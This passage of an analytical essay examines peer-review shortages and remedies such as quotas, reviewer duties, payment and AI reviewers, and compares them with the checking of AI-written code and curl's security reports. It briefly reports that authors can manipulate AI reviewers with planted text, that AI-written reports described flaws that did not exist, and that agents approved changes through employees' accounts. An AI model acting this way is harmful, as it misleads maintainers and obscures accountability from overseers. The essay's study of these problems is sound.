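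One reason may be that arXiv's submission limit is easy to get around. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) notes that the limit applies to whoever submits a paper, not to all its authors, so large collaborations can take turns. Three co-authors can post six joint papers a month. People who work alone can't do this, and they may also have less room for mistakes, because rejected submissions count towards the limit (Avasthi, 2026). Avasthi objects that arXiv now restricts how much science researchers can publish there based on how much time volunteer moderators have, even if the work is sound.

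### Rejecting papers earlier

Editors can also save reviewers' time by rejecting manuscripts without sending them for review. *The Pressure Point* (Hansen, 2026) reports that editors using the journal software ScholarOne now desk-reject 2.49 manuscripts for every one they accept, up from 1.69 in 2022. If the ratio of rejections after review to acceptances has stayed at the level Aczel and colleagues estimated, desk rejections have risen from 48% to 58% of all decisions.

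Rejecting more papers without review saves reviewers' time only by using more of editors' time, and many editors are volunteers too. More decisions also rest on a quick look, which probably favours well-known authors and polished prose. The ratio doesn't show how many of the extra rejected papers were bad. The journal that rejected Turner's manuscript in late 2026 for lack of reviewers gave no scientific reason. Such rejections mostly move the reviewing work to another journal.

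AAAI makes its early decisions after some expert review. In the process that AAAI (2026) describes for its 2027 conference, every paper gets three reviewers in the first phase. The organisers reject papers with sufficiently negative reviews, and give the others additional reviewers, for a total of up to five reviews. The new reviewers can't see the earlier reviews until they have submitted their own, which keeps their judgements independent. If x is the share of papers rejected in the first phase, then

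average reviews per paper = 5 − 2x.

If AAAI rejects half of the papers early, it needs an average of four reviews per paper, about as many as ICLR used in 2026, but the more promising papers get five. This seems a sensible use of reviewers, because Cortes and Lawrence found in the NeurIPS consistency experiment that reviewers were better at identifying poor papers than at ranking good ones.

Authors whose papers are rejected in the first phase are at a disadvantage because they can't reply to their reviewers. If a reviewer misreads a proof, nobody may notice. Early rejection also lets authors submit their papers elsewhere sooner. AAAI planned to announce its first-phase rejections on September 24, 2026, about a day before full papers were due at ICLR.

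From January 2027, TMLR will require some authors to pass an automated interview about their paper before full review takes up any reviewer's time, according to its *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026). This makes submitting harder mostly for people who don't understand their own paper, so it is better targeted than a quota, which limits careful and careless authors alike. The interview won't stop authors who understand a trivial paper, so TMLR will also demand more ambitious work. It plans to treat a paper as a class project if a few generic prompts to an AI system could produce it.

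JPART, a public administration journal, normally lets authors submit three manuscripts a year, but it considers the third only if its editors sent at least one of the first two to reviewers. This gives authors a reason not to use a submission on a weak paper.

### Requiring authors to supply reviewers

ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service for language technology conferences, has tied the number of papers it reviews to the number of reviewers it has. Its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) requires each submission from October 2026 to name a qualified person who will review or serve as a chair. One person can support at most two submissions. Papers without such a person enter a lottery for the remaining reviewing capacity, and the service can desk-reject those that lose.

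The policy is harder on newcomers than ICLR's. In the May round, 38% of submissions came from authors with no available publication record. The organisers decided against giving newcomers one free submission each, because most people whose papers contributed no reviewer had submitted only one paper. A limit like ICLR's would have removed few of those papers.

How many newcomers get a review depends on how much work everyone else does. Let s be the share of papers that bring a qualified person, d the number of reviews each of these papers supplies, and k the number of reviews every paper needs. The chance of winning the lottery is then

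s(d − k) / ((1 − s)k), up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose that every paper needs three reviews and that 62% of papers bring a reviewer, while the other 38% are from newcomers and bring none. If reviewers write three reviews for each paper they support, none are left for newcomers' papers. If they write four, 54% of newcomers' papers can be reviewed. The policy allows up to ten reviews for someone supporting two papers, or five per paper, which would be enough to cover every newcomer's paper.

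ACL Rolling Review lets authors name someone who isn't a co-author, provided that person vouches for the paper's quality. This makes gift authorship less necessary, since a senior researcher can help a newcomer without claiming credit. It could also create a market in endorsements, and ACL Rolling Review threatens to penalise or ban people who repeatedly endorse poor papers. The rule is hardest on newcomers who know nobody in the field, although the organisers plan a mentoring scheme.

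For its 2027 conference, AAAI expects all authors to join the reviewer pool unless they have a serious reason not to, and it selects reviewers from that pool by experience. Its 2026 conference had almost three times as many authors as committee members, so this rule could bring in many more people. But many of them would be inexperienced, and no rule can quickly produce the experienced reviewers and area chairs that conferences lack most.

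### Penalties and rewards for reviewers

A duty to review works only if reviewers comply. In 2025, NeurIPS let its chairs withhold reviews from authors who were late with the reviews they owed, and reject the papers of grossly negligent reviewers. The chairs reversed decisions in 11 such cases. Agarwal and colleagues warned of similar penalties for ICML 2026. The conference later rejected 497 papers because of reviewers who broke its rule on language models.

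Eleven cases among more than 20,000 reviewers could mean that the threat worked, or that chairs rarely recognise negligence. Comparing the share of late or poor reviews before and after the change would help to show which, but NeurIPS hasn't published those figures. Penalties are probably better at producing punctual reviews than careful ones, because a chair can see at once that a review is missing but has to read the paper to tell whether the reviewer read it. A reviewer can avoid the penalty by submitting a hasty report or text from a language model.

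When a conference rejects a professor's papers because the professor reviewed badly, it also punishes student co-authors who did nothing wrong. Under ACL Rolling Review's stricter policy, if the person who promised to review on a paper's behalf has an emergency and can't find a replacement, the service will reject every paper that person supports or co-authors.

Rewards avoid this unfairness. ICML offered free registration to its top 25% of reviewers, which would be about 4,500 people. But fair rewards depend on judging reviews accurately, and the NeurIPS trial of padded reviews showed that extra length easily misleads people who rate them.

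In an ICML 2025 position paper, Kim, Lee and Lee propose letting authors rate reviews and giving good reviewers formal recognition, such as badges on their public profiles. Authors tend to punish reviewers who recommend rejection, so they would rate each review after seeing only its summary, the paper's strengths and any questions. They would then see the weaknesses and the score.

Under the proposed scheme, authors would rate a review before they can read its criticisms, which makes it harder for them to retaliate against a critical reviewer. But reviewers report errors in the criticisms, so a reviewer could earn a badge for a good summary and then miss a false proof. Language models summarise well, so the scheme could also reward reviewers who use them secretly. The paper proposes a reform and doesn't test whether badges would persuade anyone to spend more time on reviews.

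### Paying reviewers

*What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?* (Chetty, Saez and Sándor, 2014) reports the best experiment on payment, which randomly assigned 1,500 referees of the *Journal of Public Economics* to four groups. The first group had six weeks to send a report, and the second had four. The third also had four weeks and was offered $100 for meeting the deadline. The editors told the fourth group that they would publish referees' turnaround times.

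The shorter deadline alone cut the median review time from 48 days to 36, and adding payment cut it to 28. Publishing turnaround times had a smaller effect, mainly on tenured professors. None of these measures much changed the share of people who agreed to review or the quality of their reports. This is some evidence against Chemistry World's suggestion that stricter deadlines put reviewers off. Payment also didn't seem to reduce referees' willingness to work unpaid, because after it stopped, those who had been paid were no slower than those who had only had the four-week deadline.

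*Critical Care Medicine*, a medical journal, tested paying reviewers for any completed review. From September 2023 to March 2024, it alternated between two-week periods in which invitations offered $250 and periods in which they offered nothing. It sent 414 invitations with the offer and 301 without. According to Slashdot's *Publishers Trial Paying Peer Reviewers*, 53% of people accepted with the offer and 48% without. That difference is small enough to be chance. The share who completed a review rose from 42% without the offer to 50% with it, an increase that *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (2025) calls modest. Editors rated 205 of the 333 reviews and found no difference in quality.

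The extra reviews were expensive, because the journal also paid people who would have reviewed for free. If p₀ is the share of invitations that lead to a review without payment and p₁ the share with it, then

cost per extra review = payment × p₁ / (p₁ − p₀).

At *Critical Care Medicine* this comes to about $1,640. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from almost zero to 15 percentage points. Paying $250 for each of the 21.8 million reviews that Aczel and colleagues estimated for 2020 would cost about $5.5 billion a year, or $1,160 per published article. Publishers could pay this from their profits or charge authors more. *When peer review drags on* warns that higher publication fees would be another barrier for early-career researchers with little funding.

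The largest improvement was at *Biology Open*, which signs contracts with reviewers in advance and pays them £220 for each review that is good and on time. After a trial on about 20 manuscripts in 2024, the journal made this its normal procedure in March 2025. Gorelick (2026), in *Biology Open 2025*, reports that the median time to a first decision after review fell from 39 days to 8.

| Journal | What changed | Willingness to review | Speed | Quality |
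|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal of Public Economics* | $100 for meeting a four-week deadline | Little or no effect | Median 28 days instead of 36 | Little or no effect |
| *Critical Care Medicine* | $250 per completed review | 50% of invitations completed instead of 42% | One day faster on average | No difference in editors' ratings |
| *Biology Open* | Contracts in advance and £220 per review | Reviewers agree in advance | Median 8 days to first decision instead of 39 | Acceptance rate unchanged |

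Money probably explains only part of the improvement at *Biology Open*. *Critical Care Medicine* offered a similar sum but kept its usual invitations, and it saved one day. Contracts remove the search for a reviewer, during which ScholarOne journals wait more than 18 days for each person who agrees. *Biology Open* also compared different years rather than randomly assigning manuscripts, and it sent fewer manuscripts to reviewers in 2025 (189, down from 208).

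The steady acceptance rate of 33–35% does not prove that reviewing stayed rigorous, although Gorelick, the journal's editor-in-chief, takes it as proof. A journal that accepted a third of its papers at random would have a steady rate too. Planting errors in a few manuscripts would be a much better test. *Biology Open*'s method may also be hard to copy at a journal that covers many topics, because it needs contracts with the right experts before the papers arrive. Even *Biology Open* sometimes had no suitable reviewer under contract and had to use ordinary invitations.

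An earlier study by Thompson and colleagues, summarised in *Duration and quality of the peer review process*, found a similar gain in speed without contracts. The median first response took 70 days with payment and 90 without. Payment had its largest effect on the slowest cases, cutting the share that took more than six months from 16% to 1%.

### Changing the invitation

Editors can also change how they word invitations, which costs almost nothing. In *Editor Fatigue*, Franceschet, Lucas and colleagues (2021) studied almost 1,500 invitations from the *Canadian Journal of Political Science* between 2017 and 2020. People the editors knew, people in Canada and junior scholars were more likely to accept. The team then tested three letters. Adding a short personal note from the editor to the automatic message may have raised acceptance, but letters about the journal's prestige or about recognition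 for reviewers did not.

That result is tentative and comes from one journal, but it fits the high acceptance rates at journals whose editors write to people they know. It also suggests that recognition, which most researchers in the Publons survey wanted, does little when it is only a sentence in a letter. Personal notes take editors' time, and reviewers might stop noticing them if every journal sent them.

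### Which remedies add expert time

Of these remedies, only duties and payment can add much expert time. A duty brings in qualified authors who would otherwise submit papers without reviewing any, and payment at *Critical Care Medicine* produced about eight more reviews per 100 invitations. These gains may come partly at the expense of other venues, because a researcher who reviews for one has less time for the others. Chetty, Saez and Sándor found no slowdown at other journals, but they tested a single journal's offer, which would not stand out if every journal paid.

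Quotas, lotteries, desk rejections and two-phase review all ration the time that experts already give, but they can still improve reviewing. If ICLR's limits had removed a tenth of its 2026 submissions and reviewers had worked the same hours, each remaining paper would have received 11% more attention. The benefit depends on which papers are removed. Quotas remove papers with little regard to quality and lotteries with none, but neither needs expert judgement to run. An editor or a first round of reviewers can choose better, but this uses some of the time that the screening is meant to save.

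ACL Rolling Review's decisions in 2026 fit the premise that quality falls before volume does. It gave its reviewers more papers in May, relaxed its requirements for reviewers in August, and limited the number of papers only in October, so it put quality at risk before it limited volume. But the October limit shows that a venue willing to refuse work can stop the decline in quality.

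## AI systems as reviewers

Caps, duties and payment can't produce new experts quickly. Language models could add reviewing capacity much faster, if they can do what an expert reviewer does. Some reviewers already use them covertly, and conferences have used them openly to advise authors, comment on human reviews and write reviews.

### Advice to authors before submission

Google's Gemini-based Paper Assistant Tool gives authors private feedback on a draft, including possible errors in proofs and experiments. STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, tried it first. According to ICLR (2026), which offered the tool to its own authors in September, 94% of STOC participants found the feedback helpful and 85% said it made their paper clearer. At ICML, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said the tool had found a significant gap that took them more than an hour to fix.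 Of those with experimental results, 31% said it had prompted them to run new experiments. NeurIPS then used an updated version, and 54.4% of respondents reported an improvement in performance, though ICLR doesn't explain what they were comparing.

All of these figures are participants' own ratings. None measures how many errors the tool missed or how many correct statements it flagged as wrong, and ICLR warns that it can do both. The answers about repairs and new experiments are more convincing than those about helpfulness, because authors rarely put in that work unless there is a real problem to fix.

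The tool can spare reviewers some errors that authors could have found themselves. It may also reduce resubmissions, if papers arrive in better shape. But every submission still needs the same number of reviews, and ICLR's reviewers can't see the feedback, so they can't use it to save time.

### Feedback on human reviews

In October and November 2024, ICLR ran a large randomised experiment to test AI feedback on reviews for its 2025 conference. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which checked reviews for vague criticisms, questions that the submission already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The organisers randomly chose papers to have none, half or all of their reviews checked. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, the system posted suggestions that only the reviewer and the program chairs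 could see. The feedback cost about 50 cents per review.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of the reviews in the control group. That comparison slightly overstates the system's effect by leaving out 3,521 reviews that were chosen for feedback but got none, mostly because they were already good. Even if reviewers revised none of those, they revised 22.4% of all the chosen reviews, so the feedback raised the revision rate by at least 13 percentage points.

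Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But these reviews came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. Revised reviews also grew by an average of 80 words, and the padding trial at NeurIPS showed that length alone can raise a review's rating. Papers with at least one chosen review were accepted 32.3% of the time, compared with 30.8% for the others, a difference small enough to be chance.

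Thakkar and colleagues designed the system to sharpen a reviewer's existing points, not to add new ones or supply missing expertise, so it would not have warned a reviewer who overlooked a false proof. Reviewers who submitted early were more likely to revise, which suggests that the feedback was most helpful to reviewers who were already conscientious.

### An AI review for every paper

AAAI went further at its 2026 conference and gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review, alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model from OpenAI examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate steps. The model could run code to check the mathematics and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised it and revised it. Generating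 all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered. At Leike's estimate of three hours per review, one extra human review of each paper would have taken about 69,000 hours.

Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each rating one review on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better than human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest gaps were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). AI reviews did worse on the other three criteria, overemphasising minor issues, making more technical errors of their own and giving slightly more unhelpful suggestions.

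Respondents volunteered for the survey and knew which reviews came from the AI system. The AI reviews also contained no score or recommendation. Authors in the padding study rated reviews much lower when they recommended rejection, which gives reviews that never do so an advantage with authors. Consistent with this, authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

Biswas and colleagues also had a language model insert 783 flaws into papers from the previous year's AAAI conference. A language model also judged whether each review had caught the flaw. The full system caught 64% of the flaws, while a single simple prompt caught 43%. *BMJ* reviewers caught 29% of the major errors in the first paper they reviewed, but those errors were different, and no human reviewers tried the AAAI test.

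The system caught 76% of the flaws in correctness but only 45% of the flaws in significance. It was therefore best at the laborious checking that a hurried reviewer is most likely to skip.

### AI reviews compared with expert reviews

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews with unusually strong human ones. The 134 human reviews covered 124 manuscripts from 2019 to 2026 and came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics feedback before they submit to a journal. Specialists choose the reviewers, who are well paid and don't know who wrote the manuscript. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

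Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and once with a purpose-built prompt and web search. The main judge was GPT-5.5, from the rival company OpenAI. For each pair of AI and human reviews, it chose the better one overall, compared the two in up to seven areas such as methods, framing and sources, and scored each from 0 to 10. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) explains that the judge saw every pair in both orders, and a review won only if the judge preferred it both times. When the judge also had the manuscript, it preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs.

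An AI judge may favour AI writing, so King and Worthington also tested human reviews rewritten in the AI's style, checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts, and asked three former journal editors to judge ten pairs of reviews each without knowing which were the AI's. The editors chose the AI review 26 times out of 30, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026). The AI reviews did better on every measure, cited no invented sources and had about a third of the human reviews' rate of incorrect claims.

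This is strong evidence that a good model can write more useful comments than a paid expert. It is weaker evidence about how well a model can judge whether a journal should publish a paper, because rapidPeer asks reviewers only to help the author. King and Worthington also didn't measure whether following the AI's advice improved authors' papers.

Two comparisons from 2026 point in opposite directions. In one, human reviewers of 119 *BMJ Open* articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In the other, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing which were AI-written. They rated the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria. The studies used different models and papers, and they measured different things. An editor can rate an AI review higher even if it covers fewer issues than the human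 reviews combined.

The largest test with human judges found a similar split. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. They judged 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper. But the AI reviewers were limited to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit. In total, the best human reviewers made about twice as many criticisms that met all three standards (544 against 259).

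GPT-5.2's criticisms were also wrong or unclear more often than those of the best human reviewers (14% compared with 8%). Opus 4.8's much lower error rate in the Harvard study suggests that newer models have improved, although the two studies used different papers, human reviewers and methods of checking.

### Scores that change

A reviewer should presumably give a paper the same score each time they review it. Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland tested whether AI models do this in *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?* (2026), in which each model reviewed 200 ICLR papers ten times. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave identical scores in all ten runs for 56.5% of papers, as Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift*. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so for only about a third.

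Voss's conclusion that such a reviewer fails at the most basic task is too harsh, because ten identical scores is a demanding standard. A model that gave every paper its usual score 94% of the time, independently in each run, would produce ten identical scores for just over half of papers. All ten scores stayed within one point for between 91.5% and 100% of papers, depending on the model. Human reviewers rarely score the same paper twice, but their scores differ from one another's by far more than the models' scores varied between runs.

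Other tests also suggest AI scores have become steadier. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reported a repeat reliability of 0.42, where 1 is perfect, for GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model that saw only abstracts. When Claude Opus 5.5 ranked papers twice, the two rankings correlated at 0.87. Steadiness also depends on the system's design. In *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), scores from a plain prompt swung by 2.8 points between identical runs, compared with 0.7 for a purpose-built system. A model can also be steady for a bad reason. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of research submissions the same grade in all four runs, partly because it failed every submission on the stricter tests.

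Changing the model is a bigger problem than repeating a run with the same one. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, gave ICLR 2027 submissions to successive versions of the same models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, recommended accepting 62% of 183 randomly chosen papers, while Opus 5.5, released in September, recommended accepting 10%. Between two Gemini models, the rate fell from 68% to 15%. Human reviewers leaned towards acceptance in about 24% of their initial ICLR reviews, so the older models were much too lenient and the newer ones too harsh. Telling both Claude versions that ICLR accepts about 30% of papers didn't make their acceptance rates converge.

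Leniency is no longer a general weakness of AI reviewers, but some are still lenient. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) compared six AI reviewers on the same 150 papers. Three of them each rated at least 96% of the papers a weak accept or better, while another did so for only 7%. A conference that applied a fixed cutoff to such scores could change its standards by switching models.

The models' rankings of papers are more stable than their accept-or-reject verdicts. On another 57 papers, the two Claude versions' rankings correlated at 0.73, even though the share they would accept differed by 44 percentage points. Guo also tested how closely a reviewer's view of a paper matched the average view of two other human reviewers. The correlation was 0.44 for Opus 5.5 and 0.23 for a single human, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

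### Shared mistakes and manipulation

AI reviewers repeat one another much more than human reviewers do. Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that 21% of pairs of criticisms from different AI reviewers made the same point, compared with 3% of pairs from different people. The AI reviewers were three models from three companies, so buying reviews from several suppliers only partly solves the problem.

A single AI review does little to reduce the variety of criticisms. On average, a second human reviewer repeated 25.8% of a human reviewer's criticisms, and an AI reviewer repeated 27.1%. Replacing all the human reviewers with AI would reduce variety much more, because the three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the criticisms that people made. Scale makes this worse, because a model that doesn't understand a certain statistical test could misjudge every paper that uses the test, whereas a human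 reviewer with the same gap may misjudge four papers in a round.

Human reviews may already be losing some of their variety. *Twice-Told Critiques* measured the share of problems in one ICLR review that also appeared in another review of the same paper. This overlap rose from 12.0% in the 2026 round to 21.3% in the 2027 round. Over the same period, the number of new problems added by a third review fell from 6.12 to 5.46. Reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written overlapped more, but overlap also rose among unflagged reviews, so the detected AI text can't explain all of the increase.

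Authors can also manipulate AI reviewers with text written for them. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) reports that this remains a weakness.

### The work left for people

AAAI's pilot added an AI review to each paper but didn't replace any human reviewers, so it didn't reduce anyone's workload. According to AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System*, people made every decision and subjective judgement, and senior committee members had to remove harmful content. Only 13.8% of committee members who answered said the AI review had changed their view of the paper, and some respondents complained about having to read such long reviews.

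If conferences do start replacing human reviews, experts will have to audit the AI reviewer. This should take far less time than reviewing every paper, because an audit can use a sample. To estimate the share e of criticisms that are wrong to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, experts must check about

n = 1.96² × e(1 − e) / d²

criticisms. If 17% are wrong and the margin is three percentage points, n is about 600, however many papers the conference receives. The scientists in the *Nature* study needed about seven minutes per rating, so the audit would take roughly 70 hours. It would take longer if mistakes cluster in certain papers, and each field would need its own. The conference would also have to repeat it for every new model, and Anthropic released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026. Checking the criticisms an AI reviewer makes also can't reveal the errors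 it misses, which requires planted errors or a second, independent review.

People also have to settle disputes. At AAAI, authors could reply to the AI review, but the system didn't respond, so human reviewers had to decide who was right. Newer models may add to this work. Guo found that Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, while Opus 4.6 listed 12. Another model checked these weaknesses against the text of 30 papers and found support for 83% of Opus 5.5's and 87% of Opus 4.6's. Although the two are almost equally accurate, Opus 5.5 therefore makes between four and five unsupported criticisms per paper, and Opus 4.6 makes between one and two.

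Judging importance seems to be the hardest task to hand over to AI. AAAI's respondents complained most often that the AI reviews misjudged a paper's novelty and significance. Newer models haven't clearly overcome this. GPT-6.1 Sol recommended rejection for 16 of 20 papers that had won awards at major conferences. On another award-winning paper, four leading models noticed the same discrepancy between the abstract and a later section but disagreed about how much it mattered, giving the paper 4, 4, 3 and 2 out of 4. Guo recommends using models to find possible problems and rank papers, while people decide how much each problem counts.

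Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, similarly accepts that AI reviews can improve papers, but argues that deciding what to publish still needs an accountable editor with human reviewers they trust. An editor can explain a decision and lose their job over a bad one.

This division of labour would need fewer expert hours per paper, but the experts would have to be good enough to catch a capable model's mistakes. Researchers now learn that skill partly by reviewing. Some AAAI respondents worried that relying on AI would weaken reviewing skills over time. A conference that gave routine reviews to a model would also lose work that helps train its future auditors.

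## Signs of the same shortage in the checking of AI output

Auditing an AI reviewer would be new work for most conferences, but other people already check AI output every day. Programmers review code that AI agents write, and maintainers of free software assess AI-written reports of security flaws. Users approve or refuse an agent's next action, and paid raters judge answers that developers use to train models. If peer review is a good precedent, this work should show the same patterns.

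### Code written by AI agents

Programmers usually propose a change to a shared program as a pull request, which others can examine before someone merges it into the program. In June 2026, AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub, a website where many software projects keep their code. Treude and Baltes (2026) cite this figure in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, which examines 50 policies, essays and announcements about the effect of agents. The most common complaint, found in 35 of them, was that reviewers couldn't keep up.

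Agents' code doesn't seem to be worse than people's, line for line. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that agents' pull requests to popular projects were no more likely than people's to show signs of security weaknesses, and needed no more follow-up work per line. But pull requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, were about eight times the median size of the others and waited longer for a first review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. If each round takes as long as before, a change needs about 12% more of a reviewer's time. A large increase in the number of changes would add much more work than that.

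The most dramatic figures on waiting come from Faros AI, which sells analytics about developers. It compared periods of low and high AI use by 22,000 developers at the same organisations. When AI use was high, the median time in review was more than five times as long, and developers merged 31.3% more pull requests without any review. Treude and Baltes warn that the second figure could be misleading. If a developer reviews a change in conversation with an agent, the pull request contains no comments and looks unreviewed.

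Research on public projects also found a lot of unreviewed code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) report in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated pull requests received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. People often told the agent what to do next instead of evaluating its work. But Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of merged agent pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written code.

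This is evidence against a simple version of the argument from precedent, in which people check less as output grows. It is less clear how much of the checking is independent. In the same data, the only person to examine 40.1% of the agents' pull requests was the developer who had started the agent, while 21.5% of human pull requests had no examiner except their author. Agents' code therefore gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

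Reviews can also become more superficial while remaining just as common. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code during seven months of 2025. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything. But the agents may have improved, and the study didn't measure code quality.

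Yu and colleagues suspect habit more than justified trust, because comments per review also fell, from 1.01 in reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their latest. But reviewers who approve a change naturally have less to say about it. Suppose that approving reviews contain no comments and that the others contain as many as ever. The approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% between the same two groups of reviews, so comments should fall to

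1.01 × (1 − 0.424) / (1 − 0.279) = 0.81.

The higher approval rate could therefore explain nearly all of the drop in comments. It probably explains less, since some approving reviews contain comments, but the drop adds little evidence that people were reading less carefully.

Reviewers also seem to judge code by who submitted it. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, studied 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics most influenced whether projects merged them, for people and agents alike. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people produced with AI received no outside review or comment, but when an agent worked alone, almost every pull request received some response from the project. A human name may reassure reviewers, much as Vernon Smith's name did in the finance experiment. Unlike that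 experiment, though, these studies didn't vary the name on identical work, and a good programmer's reputation is real evidence about the code.

Many projects now ration review. Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for. This is a stricter version of the endorsements at ACL Rolling Review. The web browser project Ladybird accepts code only from its maintainers, and OpenAI accepts no outside code for its Codex agent. GitHub lets projects cap the number of open pull requests from outsiders. Projects had adopted restrictions more often than any other response that Treude and Baltes examined. According to Ghostty's policy, agents have removed the "natural effort-based backpressure" on careless contributions. This corresponds to a fall in c, the cost of submitting, in Bergstrom and Gross's model of journal submissions.

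Refusal to review is harder to find in this evidence. Companies pay programmers to review code, and *The End of Code Review* (2026) estimates that this takes 10–15% of working hours in large organisations. It argues that AI agents now catch so many defects that human review is no longer worth the time. Whether that is true depends on how many serious defects only people would catch. The paper also calls agents' reviews deterministic, but AI models gave varying scores to the same ICLR papers.

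An agent may have approved a change even when the record shows that a person did. *Who Approved This?* (2026) is a case study of a financial technology startup where agents acted through employees' accounts. Secret AI reviews at conferences create the same problem.

### Security reports at curl

The curl project makes free software for transferring data over the internet, with many billions of installations. According to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), by project leader Daniel Stenberg, seven experienced maintainers assess reports of possible security flaws, which were arriving three or four times a week in September 2025.

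At that time curl paid for valid reports, from $500 for a minor flaw up to $10,000 for a critical one. People began submitting AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist, some of them about functions that curl doesn't contain. Stenberg said in the talk *Don't Insert Crazy!* that fewer than one in twenty reports was valid before the rewards ended. False reports took time to dismiss because someone had to check their claims.

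Stenberg first tried to change reporters' behaviour while keeping the rewards. According to LWN, a news site about free software, curl asked people to declare their use of AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. Its notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, said the rewards had given people too strong an incentive to make up problems.

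Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that the invented reports had practically disappeared by spring. Ending the rewards probably helped, but AI models were also getting better at finding real flaws, so it is unclear from curl's experience how much each contributed. etn.se's *New problem* reports that maintainers of other widely used programs, including Vim and Node.js, described the same change.

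Better reports made the shortage worse. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg saying that by May 2026 curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025. The share that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to about 15–16%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*. With 3.5 reports a week and a valid share of 5%, the team would confirm one vulnerability about every six weeks, compared with about one a week if it received seven reports and 15% were valid. Twice as many reports would therefore bring six times as many vulnerabilities to fix and announce.

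Stenberg notes in the slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that good reports also take longer to assess than bad ones. Machine learning conferences could face the same problem if AI tools make weak papers better. A reviewer can reject a paper with placeholder results in minutes, but a plausible proof may take days to check.

Unlike a journal, which can return a sound manuscript when it has no reviewers, curl can't turn away a report of a real vulnerability, because its users would remain exposed. Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that if curl declined to give a real flaw a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities), the reporter could appeal and someone else would issue one. The project has instead raised its standard for what counts as a minor vulnerability, and since October 26 it has handled reports of low and medium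 severity in public. Public handling lets more people share the work, though it doesn't reduce the work per report. It also gives attackers a little more time to exploit a flaw before curl fixes it.

Around the time of that decision, curl was receiving about ten reports a day, according to Stenberg's weekly report of October 24, 2026. The project also limited each contributor to two open pull requests, whether or not they used AI.

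In November, Anthropic sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities from an automated scan. The maintainers confirmed five (11%), Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and the last report's suggested fix would have created the flaw the report described. The scan therefore found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases but usually exaggerated its importance, though curl's stricter standard explains part of the low confirmation rate. AI reviewers at AAAI also had trouble judging importance.

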